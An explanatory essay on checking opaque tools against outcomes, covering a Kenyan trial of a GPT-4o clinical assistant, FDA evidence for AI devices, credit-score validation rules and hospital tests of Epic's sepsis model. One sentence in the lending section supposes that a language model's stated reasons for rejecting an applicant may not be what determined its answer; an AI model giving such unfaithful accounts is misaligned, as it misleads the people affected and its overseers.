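Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma, treat patients without a doctor at hand. Its tool, AI Consult, sends an officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, where red means a critical concern. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly gave the tool to 52 officers and withheld it from 51. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Physicians judged the cases without knowing which patients had been in the AI group.

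Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction changed because the trial randomised officers instead of patients, which left the two groups unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, while another contributed 90 and 585. If failures were more common at some clinics than at others, the raw comparison would be unfair. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but does not mention that the raw rate was slightly higher with AI.

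The trial was large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which was an optimistic target for an on-screen second opinion. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

The tool did improve the notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, physicians were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had found that in 39,849 earlier visits, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Some of those investigators worked for Penda and others for OpenAI. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they weren't feeling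 better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the officers who had the tool and answered a survey said it improved their care, but satisfaction is weak evidence of benefit, since Banbar's customers were satisfied too.

In both studies physicians judged the care largely from the notes, and the tool prompts officers to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent improvement may be in the record rather than the treatment. Even where the treatment did improve, better notes are only a proxy for recovery, as fewer extra heartbeats were for survival. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that outcomes that are easy to trace to the model tend to matter less to patients, while those that matter most, such as death, depend on many other things. Randomisation can separate the tool's effect from these other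 influences, but this requires a very large trial if the effect is small and the outcome rare.

Evidence on harm is weaker still. Physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice behind red alerts and rated 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 outside it died or were hospitalized, and reviewers attributed none of these cases to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm. Some drugs, such as the painkiller rofecoxib, have passed the trials required for approval and turned out to be dangerous once they were on sale.

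Expert review can't easily fill this gap, because reviewers don't agree on what is harmful. Penda's own quality team audited 100 outputs from the tool's first version and rated none unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers a tool in 16 Kenyan clinics in mid-2024, very probably the same version. Its panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records, or 7.8%, and 67 of them ended up in the officers' final notes. If the true rate was 7.8%, a random sample of 100 would contain no harmful outputs only about three times in 10,000. The two sets of reviewers must have used different standards, unless the tools differed more than they appear to. Counting deaths and hospital admissions avoids most of this disagreement.

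### What companies show before selling an AI device

Few AI devices in American medicine have been through trials like these. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices allowed onto the market by July 2023. Six of the summaries, under 1%, reported a randomised trial. (The paper's figure of 1.6% counts only the 368 devices whose summaries stated a study design.) Three reported patient outcomes, and fewer than a quarter gave the device's sensitivity.

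A second count, of 903 devices up to August 2024, is a little more favourable. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports that 55.9% had some study of clinical performance, most often using past records. For almost a quarter, the company said it had done no such study. Fewer than a third of the studies gave results by sex, so a buyer often can't tell whether a tool works equally well for men and women.

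The law explains much of this. About 97% of the devices that Lin and colleagues examined reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older device may never have had a rigorous clinical test. Drug companies have had to prove that their drugs are effective since 1962, but Lin and colleagues point out that AI devices have no comparable predefined standard for evidence of efficacy and safety.

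Summaries can leave out studies that exist, so these counts don't prove that the devices are untested, let alone bad. About 39% of the devices in the first count had some peer-reviewed research behind them. Not every device needs a randomised trial. For software that measures liver volume on a scan, a comparison with careful manual measurements may be enough. But a program that changes who gets treated can harm patients as the CAST drugs did, and the doctors who use it usually have no trial to consult.

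### Tools without a fixed use

A flecainide tablet contains the same molecule in every pharmacy, but the intervention in the Kenyan trial was much less stable. It combined the May 2025 release of GPT-4o with Penda's written instructions and alert thresholds, and Penda's officers used it in urban clinics that already audited their care. Each of these could affect the result. Korom and colleagues report that in early testing the tool raised so many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories that Penda chose a more lenient threshold. The instructions mainly set that threshold, so editing a few sentences can change the tool's effect as much as changing a dose can change a drug's.

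Penda could also switch models, because it designed AI Consult to work with any of them. Agweyu and colleagues therefore call their result a benchmark for its time rather than a fixed estimate. By the time they published it in June 2026, developers had released several newer models.

Even a tool with a single purpose has this problem. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that Norwegian screening had detected, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, only patients with the top score get a second radiologist, so the newer version would divide the work differently. Version 2.1 may well be better, but the trial did not test it.

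Drug regulators usually let a company copy an existing drug without repeating the original trials if it shows that its version delivers the same active ingredient to the blood in the same amounts. No agreed test of this kind exists for two versions of a language model. A developer can show that the new version scores higher on a set of questions, but that score is another surrogate. Running a new trial for each version would be slow, since MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its interval-cancer results.

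Test scores for the model alone are a poor substitute for a trial, which measures how people perform with the tool. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so a hospital that bought it on that basis would have overestimated how much it would help physicians.

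General-purpose models also make it hard to decide what a trial should measure. A trial of a heart drug can count heart deaths, but AI Consult comments on everything from rashes to malaria, and Agweyu and colleagues consider the right main outcome for such a tool an open question. NPR describes a visit where AI Consult prompted an officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, the harm might not have shown up within 14 days, so a trial like this one could miss one of the tool's most valuable effects.

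A label like flecainide's is therefore possible for a product built on a general-purpose model for a particular job, but not for the model itself. Based on the trial, a label for AI Consult could specify that it is for clinical officers in urban outpatient clinics, and name the model and instructions it uses. It could also state that the tool improves notes, that nobody has shown it to reduce treatment failure, that its rare harms are unknown and, as a drug label would, that nobody can fully explain how it works. No regulator has required such a label, and Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit.

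The hospital doctor who has a chatbot summarise a record could not use that label even if it existed. GPT-4o may be able to both summarise a chart and check a diagnosis, but the Kenyan trial tested only the checking, with users and instructions different from hers. When she prescribes a drug for an unlisted use, she at least knows that the same molecule has passed trials for some other use and at what dose, but there may be no tested use to compare with hers when she pastes a record into a public chatbot.

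## How lenders check secret credit scores against repayment

American lenders have relied for decades on credit scores whose formulas they cannot see. Fair Isaac, which makes the FICO score, publishes the broad categories it considers, such as payment history and the amount a person owes, but keeps the exact calculation secret. Lenders can still check the score because within a few years they know which borrowers repaid. A doctor who acts on an AI summary rarely learns as clearly whether the summary was right.

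### From loan officers to scorecards

Bill Fair and Earl Isaac developed the first commercial scoring systems in 1958 for American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis. Loan officers at the time judged applications by experience, often as a series of hurdles, so an otherwise strong applicant could be rejected for failing one. To build a scoring system, analysts instead compare past borrowers who repaid with those who didn't, find the facts that best separate the two groups, and give each fact a number of points. Fishelson-Holstine (2004), in *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations*, says analysts may find hundreds of facts with some predictive value, but a finished system usually uses eight to twelve because many of the others overlap or are unreliable.

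Fishelson-Holstine reports that the first systems cut late payment by up to 20–30% without reducing the number of loans. This figure calls for some caution because Fishelson-Holstine was then a vice president of Fair Isaac, which sold the systems. In its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), the Federal Reserve found that much of the data comparing scoring with human judgement was proprietary and many years old. But lenders could check their own results, and by the end of the 1970s, 60% of the largest American banks used scoring for at least one type of credit.

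Developers built most early scoring systems for individual lenders. In 1989 Fair Isaac released a general score based on national credit bureau files, which record how people have handled debts to many lenders. A lender could now assess someone it had never dealt with, but it received only a number from a formula that another company owned. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, recommended Fair Isaac's score, known as the FICO score, for mortgages. By 2004 Fair Isaac estimated that more than 75% of new American mortgages involved a FICO score.

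### The legal test for a scoring system

Regulation B, which implements the federal law against discrimination in lending, defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system. To qualify, a system must meet four conditions:

- Its developers compared creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants who had applied within a reasonably recent period.
- They designed it to judge creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business purposes, such as limiting bad debts.
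- They developed and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
- Someone revalidates it periodically and adjusts it if its predictions get worse.

A lender may buy such a system from another company, and the regulation does not require it to see the formula. But a lender with too few loans of its own to validate the system at first must do so once it has enough. If the system fails this check, it no longer qualifies for that lender, even if it still works for other lenders. The law already makes some users of a secret tool responsible for testing it on their own cases, much as some hospitals now do with clinical algorithms.

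A lender may still use a system that fails the test, but the regulation then treats the system's decisions as ordinary human judgement. The main practical difference is that a system that passes may use an applicant's age as a factor, as long as age doesn't count against people aged 62 or over. A lender without such a system may consider age only in more limited ways.

### Checking each band of scores

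Lenders usually set a cutoff and refuse applicants who score below it. Fishelson-Holstine gives the example of a lender that wants odds of at least 20 to 1, meaning 20 good loans for every bad one. To find the cutoff, the lender sorts its past loans into bands by score and counts the defaults in each band.

Suppose the lowest band it accepts is 660 to 679, and that it has made 1,000 loans in this band (the numbers are invented). The vendor then updates the formula, and the lender makes another 1,000 loans to people who score in the same band:

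| | Repaid | Defaulted | Good loans per bad loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 960 | 40 | 24 |
| After the update | 940 | 60 | about 16 |

The band met the lender's standard before the update but not after it, so the lender raises its cutoff to 680, provided that the next band still meets the standard. The lender can do this without seeing the formula or knowing whether the update caused the extra defaults. Even if a recession caused them instead, loans in that band would be too risky for this lender.

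The lender needs enough loans for this check to be reliable. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to about 48 defaults per 1,000 loans. A band with that true rate would produce 60 or more defaults about 4% of the time by chance, so the lender has fairly good reason to think the band has become too risky. The earlier pass is weaker evidence that the band was within the limit, since a band at the limit would produce 40 or fewer defaults about one time in seven. A small lender with 100 loans in the band might see four defaults before the update and six after it, and could conclude almost nothing from the difference.

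The check is also slow. Mortgage lenders commonly define a default as a payment at least 90 days late within two years of the loan. A lender that waits for new loans to reach that age could use the wrong cutoff for two years. It can avoid much of the delay if the vendor applies the new formula to past borrowers' credit files from the time they applied. The lender already knows who repaid, so it can compare the old and new scores immediately.

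A lender can't rely on another lender's cutoff. Fishelson-Holstine writes that the odds of repayment at a given score vary between lenders, between groups of loans and over time. The score is meant to rank applicants by risk, and each lender has to find out for itself how much risk a particular score represents.

### The reasons a refused applicant must get

Counting defaults helps the lender, but a person who has been refused a loan needs to know why. Under Regulation B, the lender must give her the main specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that her score was too low is not enough. If the lender based the decision on a score, the reasons must be factors that actually counted in it, even if she can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

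The commentary accepts, as one method, comparing the applicant's points with those of people who just passed. Suppose she received 15 points for paying on time, where people just above the cutoff averaged 40. She received 28 for her credit card balances, against an average of 38, and 25 for the length of her credit history, against 27. The lender would give late payments as the first reason and high balances as the second.

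This comparison requires the points, which the lender doesn't have. In practice, the credit bureau sends a few reason codes with the score, and the lender passes them on. A lender can judge the score's accuracy without any internals, but the reasons must come from someone who has the formula, and the lender can't easily check them. It can verify that the applicant paid late, but not that late payment lowered her score the most.

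A large language model could make this harder, because the reasons it gives for rejecting an application may not be what determined its answer. An applicant who spends a year correcting the wrong thing would be worse off than if she had received no reason.

### How Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test rival scores

For years, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted only one family of scores, an older set of FICO models known as Classic FICO. In 2018 Congress required that any score they demand come from a model they have validated and approved. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates both companies, set out how they must do this in FHFA's *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019). The process has four phases:

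| Phase | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitation | The companies publish their requirements after FHFA has approved them | At least 90 days before applications open |
| Applications | Developers pay a fee, certify that the model meets fair-lending rules, and show that lenders already use it | 120 days in the first round |
| Credit score assessment | The companies test the score by itself | 180 days, plus up to 60 more |
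| Business assessment | Each company tests the score in its own systems and weighs costs, fair lending and competition | 240 days |

The companies then propose a decision, which FHFA must approve or reject within 45 days unless it extends the deadline. Developers may use testimonials from lenders to show that a score is in use, but not as evidence that it works, which is how the makers of Banbar used letters from grateful diabetics.

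To pass the third phase, a score must meet three criteria. It must be accurate, meaning it ranks borrowers correctly by risk of default. It must be reliable, meaning it stays accurate through the economic cycle. The companies therefore test it on loans from at least two points in the cycle, one of them earlier than the data the developer used to build it. It must also have integrity, meaning it uses relevant data that reasonably cover a borrower's credit history. The companies can test accuracy and reliability with only scores and repayment records, but testing integrity may require information about how the score was developed, such as whether the developer left out data it could have used.

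The rule also requires tests on subgroups, including people with few or old entries in their credit files. FHFA expects scores to be less accurate for these people, and notes that accuracy matters a great deal for them because their scores are likely to fall close to the cutoff.

In the first round, a new score had to meet a benchmark that FHFA expected the companies to base on Classic FICO's accuracy. In later rounds, a new score must be more accurate than any score the companies require at the time. No round requires anyone to explain why one formula is more accurate than another.

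Reaching a decision took much longer than the time limits suggest. FHFA's *Credit Scores* gives the history up to 2 October 2026. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac invited applications in February 2020 and validated Classic FICO that November. In October 2022, FHFA announced that two newer models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, had also passed. The three national credit bureaus own the company behind VantageScore. A limited rollout in April 2026 first let lenders use VantageScore 4.0 for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and all approved lenders have been able to use it since 9 September 2026. FICO 10T is also approved, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac don't yet accept loans with it. Classic FICO remains in use and has no retirement date.

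It took three and a half years to go from approval to first use, partly because insurers, investors and lenders all had to adjust their systems. FHFA had allowed for up to two years. A process this slow could not keep up with language models, and neither could a new clinical trial for every version.

The companies have since published historical scores from both new models for loans they acquired from April 2013 to September 2025. This lets outsiders examine how the scores performed without seeing either formula. In 2019, FHFA declined to require the companies to share the data behind their earlier tests because such data are proprietary and may be costly to obtain. An AI developer could similarly publish its tool's past outputs along with what later happened in each case.

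Lenders may now choose Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0 for each loan, which creates a risk that validating each score separately does not address. If a lender looks at both scores and submits the more favourable one, loans with a given score will be riskier on average than if the lender had picked the model in advance. Some commenters on the 2019 rule warned about this. FHFA requires lenders to use one model for all borrowers on a loan, and says that it and the companies will develop further protections as appropriate.

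### What bank regulators ask when a vendor withholds its code

Banks also buy models that detect fraud, value property or forecast losses. In 2011 American regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing the risks of all such models. The regulators told banks to ask vendors for evidence of how they had developed and tested a product, and to check a vendor's model against the bank's own outcomes. On 17 April 2026 three agencies jointly replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*). The same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

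SR 26-2 applies the same principles to a vendor's model, even though the vendor may not hand over its code, data or method. It says a bank should learn what it can about the model's design, data and performance, then keep comparing the model's outputs with what happens. For models that are hard to assess in theory, it suggests more practical checks, such as comparing them with other models. It also recommends "effective challenge", or review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed.

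These recommendations describe careful use of a secret model quite well, but they are not binding, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism." According to a footnote, regulators may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Davis Polk notes that many people had found the 2011 version too prescriptive and, in important places, unclear. The new text gives banks more freedom to fit their checks to the risk, but it makes it harder to tell when a bank has done too little.

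SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions such as making payments, because the agencies consider both new and quickly changing. It still covers other kinds of AI. The agencies tell banks to rely on their own risk management for any tools it excludes. In April the OCC promised that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI. According to Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), the request was still only planned in June, though examiners were already asking banks how they used AI in lending and how they oversaw vendors. The agencies don't appear to have published it by early December 2026. In September they did invite comments on proposed guidance for managing third-party risk, a related subject, according to the Federal Reserve's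 *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions and risk levels that examiners may use. On 4 November, the national regulator, the OCC, followed with a framework called *Super Intelligence* (2026), a recent executive order's term for AI. The OCC advises examiners to judge an AI system by the harm it could do rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can move money may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

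The OCC's framework covers credit decisions and suggests many controls, including human approval before a bank acts on an output. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. A bank that uses a language model in lending must still obey the fair-lending laws, but no federal guidance yet sets out how much testing is enough.

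### Applicants who never got a loan

A lender can count the approved borrowers who defaulted, but not the refused applicants who would have repaid, because it never lent to them. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people, of whom 150 would have defaulted. The odds of repayment in that group are less than 6 to 1, so a lender that requires 20 to 1 was right by its own standard to refuse them. But its records will never show that the other 850 would have repaid. If the score is too harsh on some of these people, the lender won't find the mistake by checking the score bands above the cutoff.

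The missing outcomes can also distort a comparison between two scores. The tests under the 2019 rule use only mortgages that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac bought, and lenders had approved these with the help of Classic FICO. Several people who commented on the rule pointed to a known bias that makes new scores seem more accurate than old ones when they are not. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose each score is either high or low, and applicants are divided equally among the four possible combinations. If everyone received a loan, these shares would default:

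| | High new score | Low new score |
|---|---|---|
| High old score | 2% | 6% |
| Low old score | 6% | 18% |

The two scores are equally good, since with either one, 4% of applicants with a high score and 12% of those with a low score would default. But a lender that used the old score lent only to people in the top row. In its records, the new score separates borrowers who default 2% of the time from those who default 6% of the time, while the old score seems useless because every borrower had a high one. Real lenders also weigh other facts and approve some people with low scores, so the distortion is usually smaller.

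FHFA reports that FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 exceeded its thresholds and predict default better than Classic FICO. They may well be better predictors, since they use additional data such as rent payments. But part of their measured advantage could come from how the test loans were selected. For this reason, some commenters wanted FHFA to require new scores to outperform the old one, and one proposed a minimum margin. FHFA chose not to set a margin in the rule. The published historical scores can't show whether selection contributed to the advantage, because they too cover only loans that the companies acquired.

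A lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of applicants below its cutoff. More of them would default, which would cost the lender money, but the sample would show how many good borrowers the cutoff excludes. The lender can also check whether refused applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere, though another lender may have accepted them because it knew something good about them. The 2019 rule allows limited pilot programmes for scores that lack a track record. One commenter suggested using a pilot to test a new score on borrowers without credit scores whom the companies had assessed by hand, though those borrowers had also been approved for loans.

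### Why accuracy does not settle fairness

A score can rank borrowers well overall and still treat one group unfairly. Suppose 5% of all borrowers with a score of 680 default, but only 3% of recent immigrants with that score do. Overall, 19 borrowers repay for each one who defaults, which is close to a 20-to-1 standard. But the lender charges an immigrant with a score of 680 for more risk than she presents, and it rejects one with a slightly lower score who is as likely to repay as borrowers it accepts.

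Congress asked the Federal Reserve to study how credit scoring affects different groups. For the 2007 report, the researchers considered auditing existing models, but they would have needed each model's weights, the data its developers had used, and the race and other traits of the people in those data. Lenders generally don't have information on borrowers' race and other traits except for mortgages, and developers usually remove names and Social Security numbers from their samples. So even complete access to the formulas would not have been enough for the audit.

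The Federal Reserve therefore used the industry's usual methods to build its own scoring model, and studied that. It found that people with the same score repaid at different rates on average depending on their demographic group, and that recent immigrants repaid somewhat better than their scores predicted. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that results from a research model can suggest problems that may arise in scoring, but can't establish whether any particular commercial score has them.

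FHFA's rule covers fairness separately from accuracy. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac must compare a new score's effects on protected groups with those of the current score, and consider how the new score would affect access to credit. Developers must also certify that their model uses no factor that is "highly correlated solely with" a trait such as race. The word "solely" weakens this certification because it still allows a factor linked to both race and repayment. People who audit AI models for fairness must also choose what to compare.

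### Tools whose mistakes have no due date

Lenders can check a secret score because a default is easy to define and appears in their accounts whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. They also make thousands of similar loans, and they or the companies that buy the loans lose money if the score is wrong. If a language model gave each applicant a risk score, a bank could check it as it checks scores now, by sorting the loans into bands by score and counting the defaults in each band. SR 26-2's exclusion of generative AI therefore doesn't mean that such a tool is untestable.

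The method works less well if the model only summarises the application for a loan officer. If the borrower defaults, the summary may have left out a debt, the officer may have misjudged a good summary, or the borrower may have lost her job. The bank could detect a large effect by comparing defaults across many loans made with and without summaries, but it could not tell from the defaults which summaries were wrong.

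In medicine, treatment can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm. If a tool warns of an infection and the doctor gives antibiotics in time, the patient never becomes ill. But some AI outputs can later be checked almost as clearly as a credit score can be checked against repayment. A biopsy can confirm or contradict a tool's reading of a scan, and a lawyer can look up whether a case cited by a model exists.

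Chart summaries have no later outcome like repayment to check them against, but a hospital could create its own record. Each month, it could draw a random sample of summaries and pay a second doctor to read the full charts and record every important fact the summaries left out, using definitions the hospital had set beforehand. With enough summaries, the hospital could tell whether omissions became more common after an update. It would have to decide how much of the time saved by the tool to spend on this second reading.

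## Testing a purchased clinical algorithm on local patients

A hospital already holds the records it needs to check some purchased tools. If a program flags a patient as developing sepsis, her chart will usually show within days whether she did. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive it if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic, which also supplied the summary tool tested in San Diego, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, although outsiders had barely tested it.

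### What Michigan found in its own records

Epic's information sheet put the model's AUROC at 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a check on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, and got 0.63. They did not need the model's formula. They collected the scores it had given each patient and worked out from the records who had developed sepsis and when. They ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already stepped in, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains. Then they compared the scores of patients who developed sepsis with those of patients who didn't. Their published figures give these counts for an alert threshold of 6:

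| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Most of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis had received antibiotics promptly anyway, but 183 had not. Doctors were therefore late in treating sepsis in about one of every 38 patients the model flagged.

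Singh objected to how Epic had defined and dated sepsis, not to its arithmetic. Epic had counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them that way, and had dated onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics to calculate its score, so if a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed them, the score could rise and the model could get credit for detecting what the doctor already suspected. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite a later evaluation in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only scores from before treatment began.

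Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic said the Michigan researchers had chosen a hypothetical low threshold and skipped the tuning the model needs before use. Choosing another threshold would not have changed the AUROC of 0.63, which covers every possible threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than 67% of the sepsis cases. The complaint about tuning is stronger, because the model might have done better if someone had adjusted it to Michigan's patients. But if so, hospitals could not use Epic's published figures to predict how the model would perform as delivered.

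### The second version

Other hospitals got different results with the first version. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested it on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, using a threshold of 6, which they say Epic recommended. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window. Conditions also changed within a single hospital. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that the model may have become less accurate as the mix of patients changed, but that even accurate alerts can overwhelm a ward full of very sick people.

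In 2022 Epic released a second version. It uses a different kind of model, a large set of decision trees, and Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by clinical criteria instead of a billing code. Hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

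Four large health systems have since tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that it beat the first version at every site and on every measure. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Specificity in the table is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model correctly left alone:

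| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The thresholds matter most to a hospital about to switch the model on. Although Michigan and Emory had both retrained the model on their own patients, neither could have taken the right threshold from the other's results. Michigan would have caught well under 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have faced many more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14.

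The figures also leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded first-hour scores for patients who had no blood count yet, because these scores are unreliable. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If those patients are counted as missed, the model flagged about 42% of the hospital's cases (0.60 × 0.70). A hospital needs this lower figure to know how many of its septic patients the tool will flag, although many of the excluded patients were already septic when they arrived, so an early warning might not have helped them much.

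### The same tool in two hospitals

As with the invented screening tool described earlier, a sepsis model's alerts are right less often where the disease is rarer. If s is the model's sensitivity, c its specificity and r the share of patients with the disease, then

positive predictive value = sr / [sr + (1 − c)(1 − r)].

The top line counts true alerts, and the bottom line adds the false ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an Epic sepsis model a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6% at a threshold of 25. Suppose two hospitals use a model with exactly these figures on 10,000 patients each. One has a sepsis rate of 7.1% and the other 2.2%, the highest and lowest rates among the four health systems before exclusions:

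| | Rate of 7.1% | Rate of 2.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 710 | 220 |
| True alerts | 440 | 136 |
| False alerts | 1,152 | 1,213 |
| Positive predictive value | 28% | 10% |

Roughly one in four alerts in the first hospital would be for a patient who has sepsis, compared with one in ten in the second. Nurses in the second hospital might well start to ignore the alerts, and they would have a reason that doesn't apply in the first.

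A hospital can't replace a local test by putting its own disease rate into the formula with another study's sensitivity and specificity, because those can also differ between hospitals. Among the four health systems, Michigan had more than twice MetroHealth's rate of sepsis, so by the formula alone its alerts should have been right more often. They were right 13% of the time, against 20% at MetroHealth, because the model wrongly flagged 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis and only 4% of MetroHealth's. Michigan's site was a large referral hospital, which treats many people who are very ill with something else. Their test results can look like sepsis, which makes it harder for the model to distinguish them from patients who have it. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern within one health system, where the AUROC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments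 and 0.76 in intensive care.

### Running a tool in silence

A test on past records can be out of date by the time a hospital finishes it. A test on current patients can make the algorithm look more accurate than it is if clinicians can see the alerts. Researchers usually identify sepsis partly by whether a doctor ordered cultures (lab tests for infection) and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them for a patient who would have recovered anyway, that patient may be counted as a case of sepsis, and the alert will seem correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, but they found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch to the new version, which is some reassurance.

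Hospitals can avoid the problem with a silent trial, in which the tool scores patients in real time but nobody treating them sees the scores. Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, ran one in nine hospitals between March and August 2024, before deciding whether to use Epic's second version. The model scored patients every 15 minutes, and the software stored the scores in the record, hidden from clinicians. Dutta and colleagues then compared the scores from 198,494 visits with what happened to the patients.

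The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three definitions of sepsis it was tested against. The share of patients with sepsis also varied by definition, from 1.2% to 2.9%. American hospitals and researchers already use all three definitions, so a vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three AUROCs. The ranking of the definitions also changes with the measure. The definition that gave an AUROC of 0.94 had the fewest cases, and at its best-balanced threshold only 7% of alerts were right, compared with 11% for the definition on which the hospitals had trained the model.

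The silent trial also let the hospitals estimate each threshold's missed cases and false alarms before any nurse received an alert. Under the definition used to train the model, a threshold of 9 would have caught 82% of cases. About one visit in five would have triggered an alert, and 11% of alerts would have been correct. Raising the threshold until the model caught only 60% of cases would have made 20% of alerts correct. No threshold made more than half of the alerts correct. Managers can choose a threshold only if they have decided how many false alarms their staff can handle.

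Dutta and colleagues also tested the model using only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis, and conclude that its performance held up. But under the sepsis definition used for training, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common early step when sepsis is suspected. At the four health systems, the equivalent drop was much smaller, at most 0.02. A hospital that wants warnings before its own doctors suspect sepsis should therefore run this check itself.

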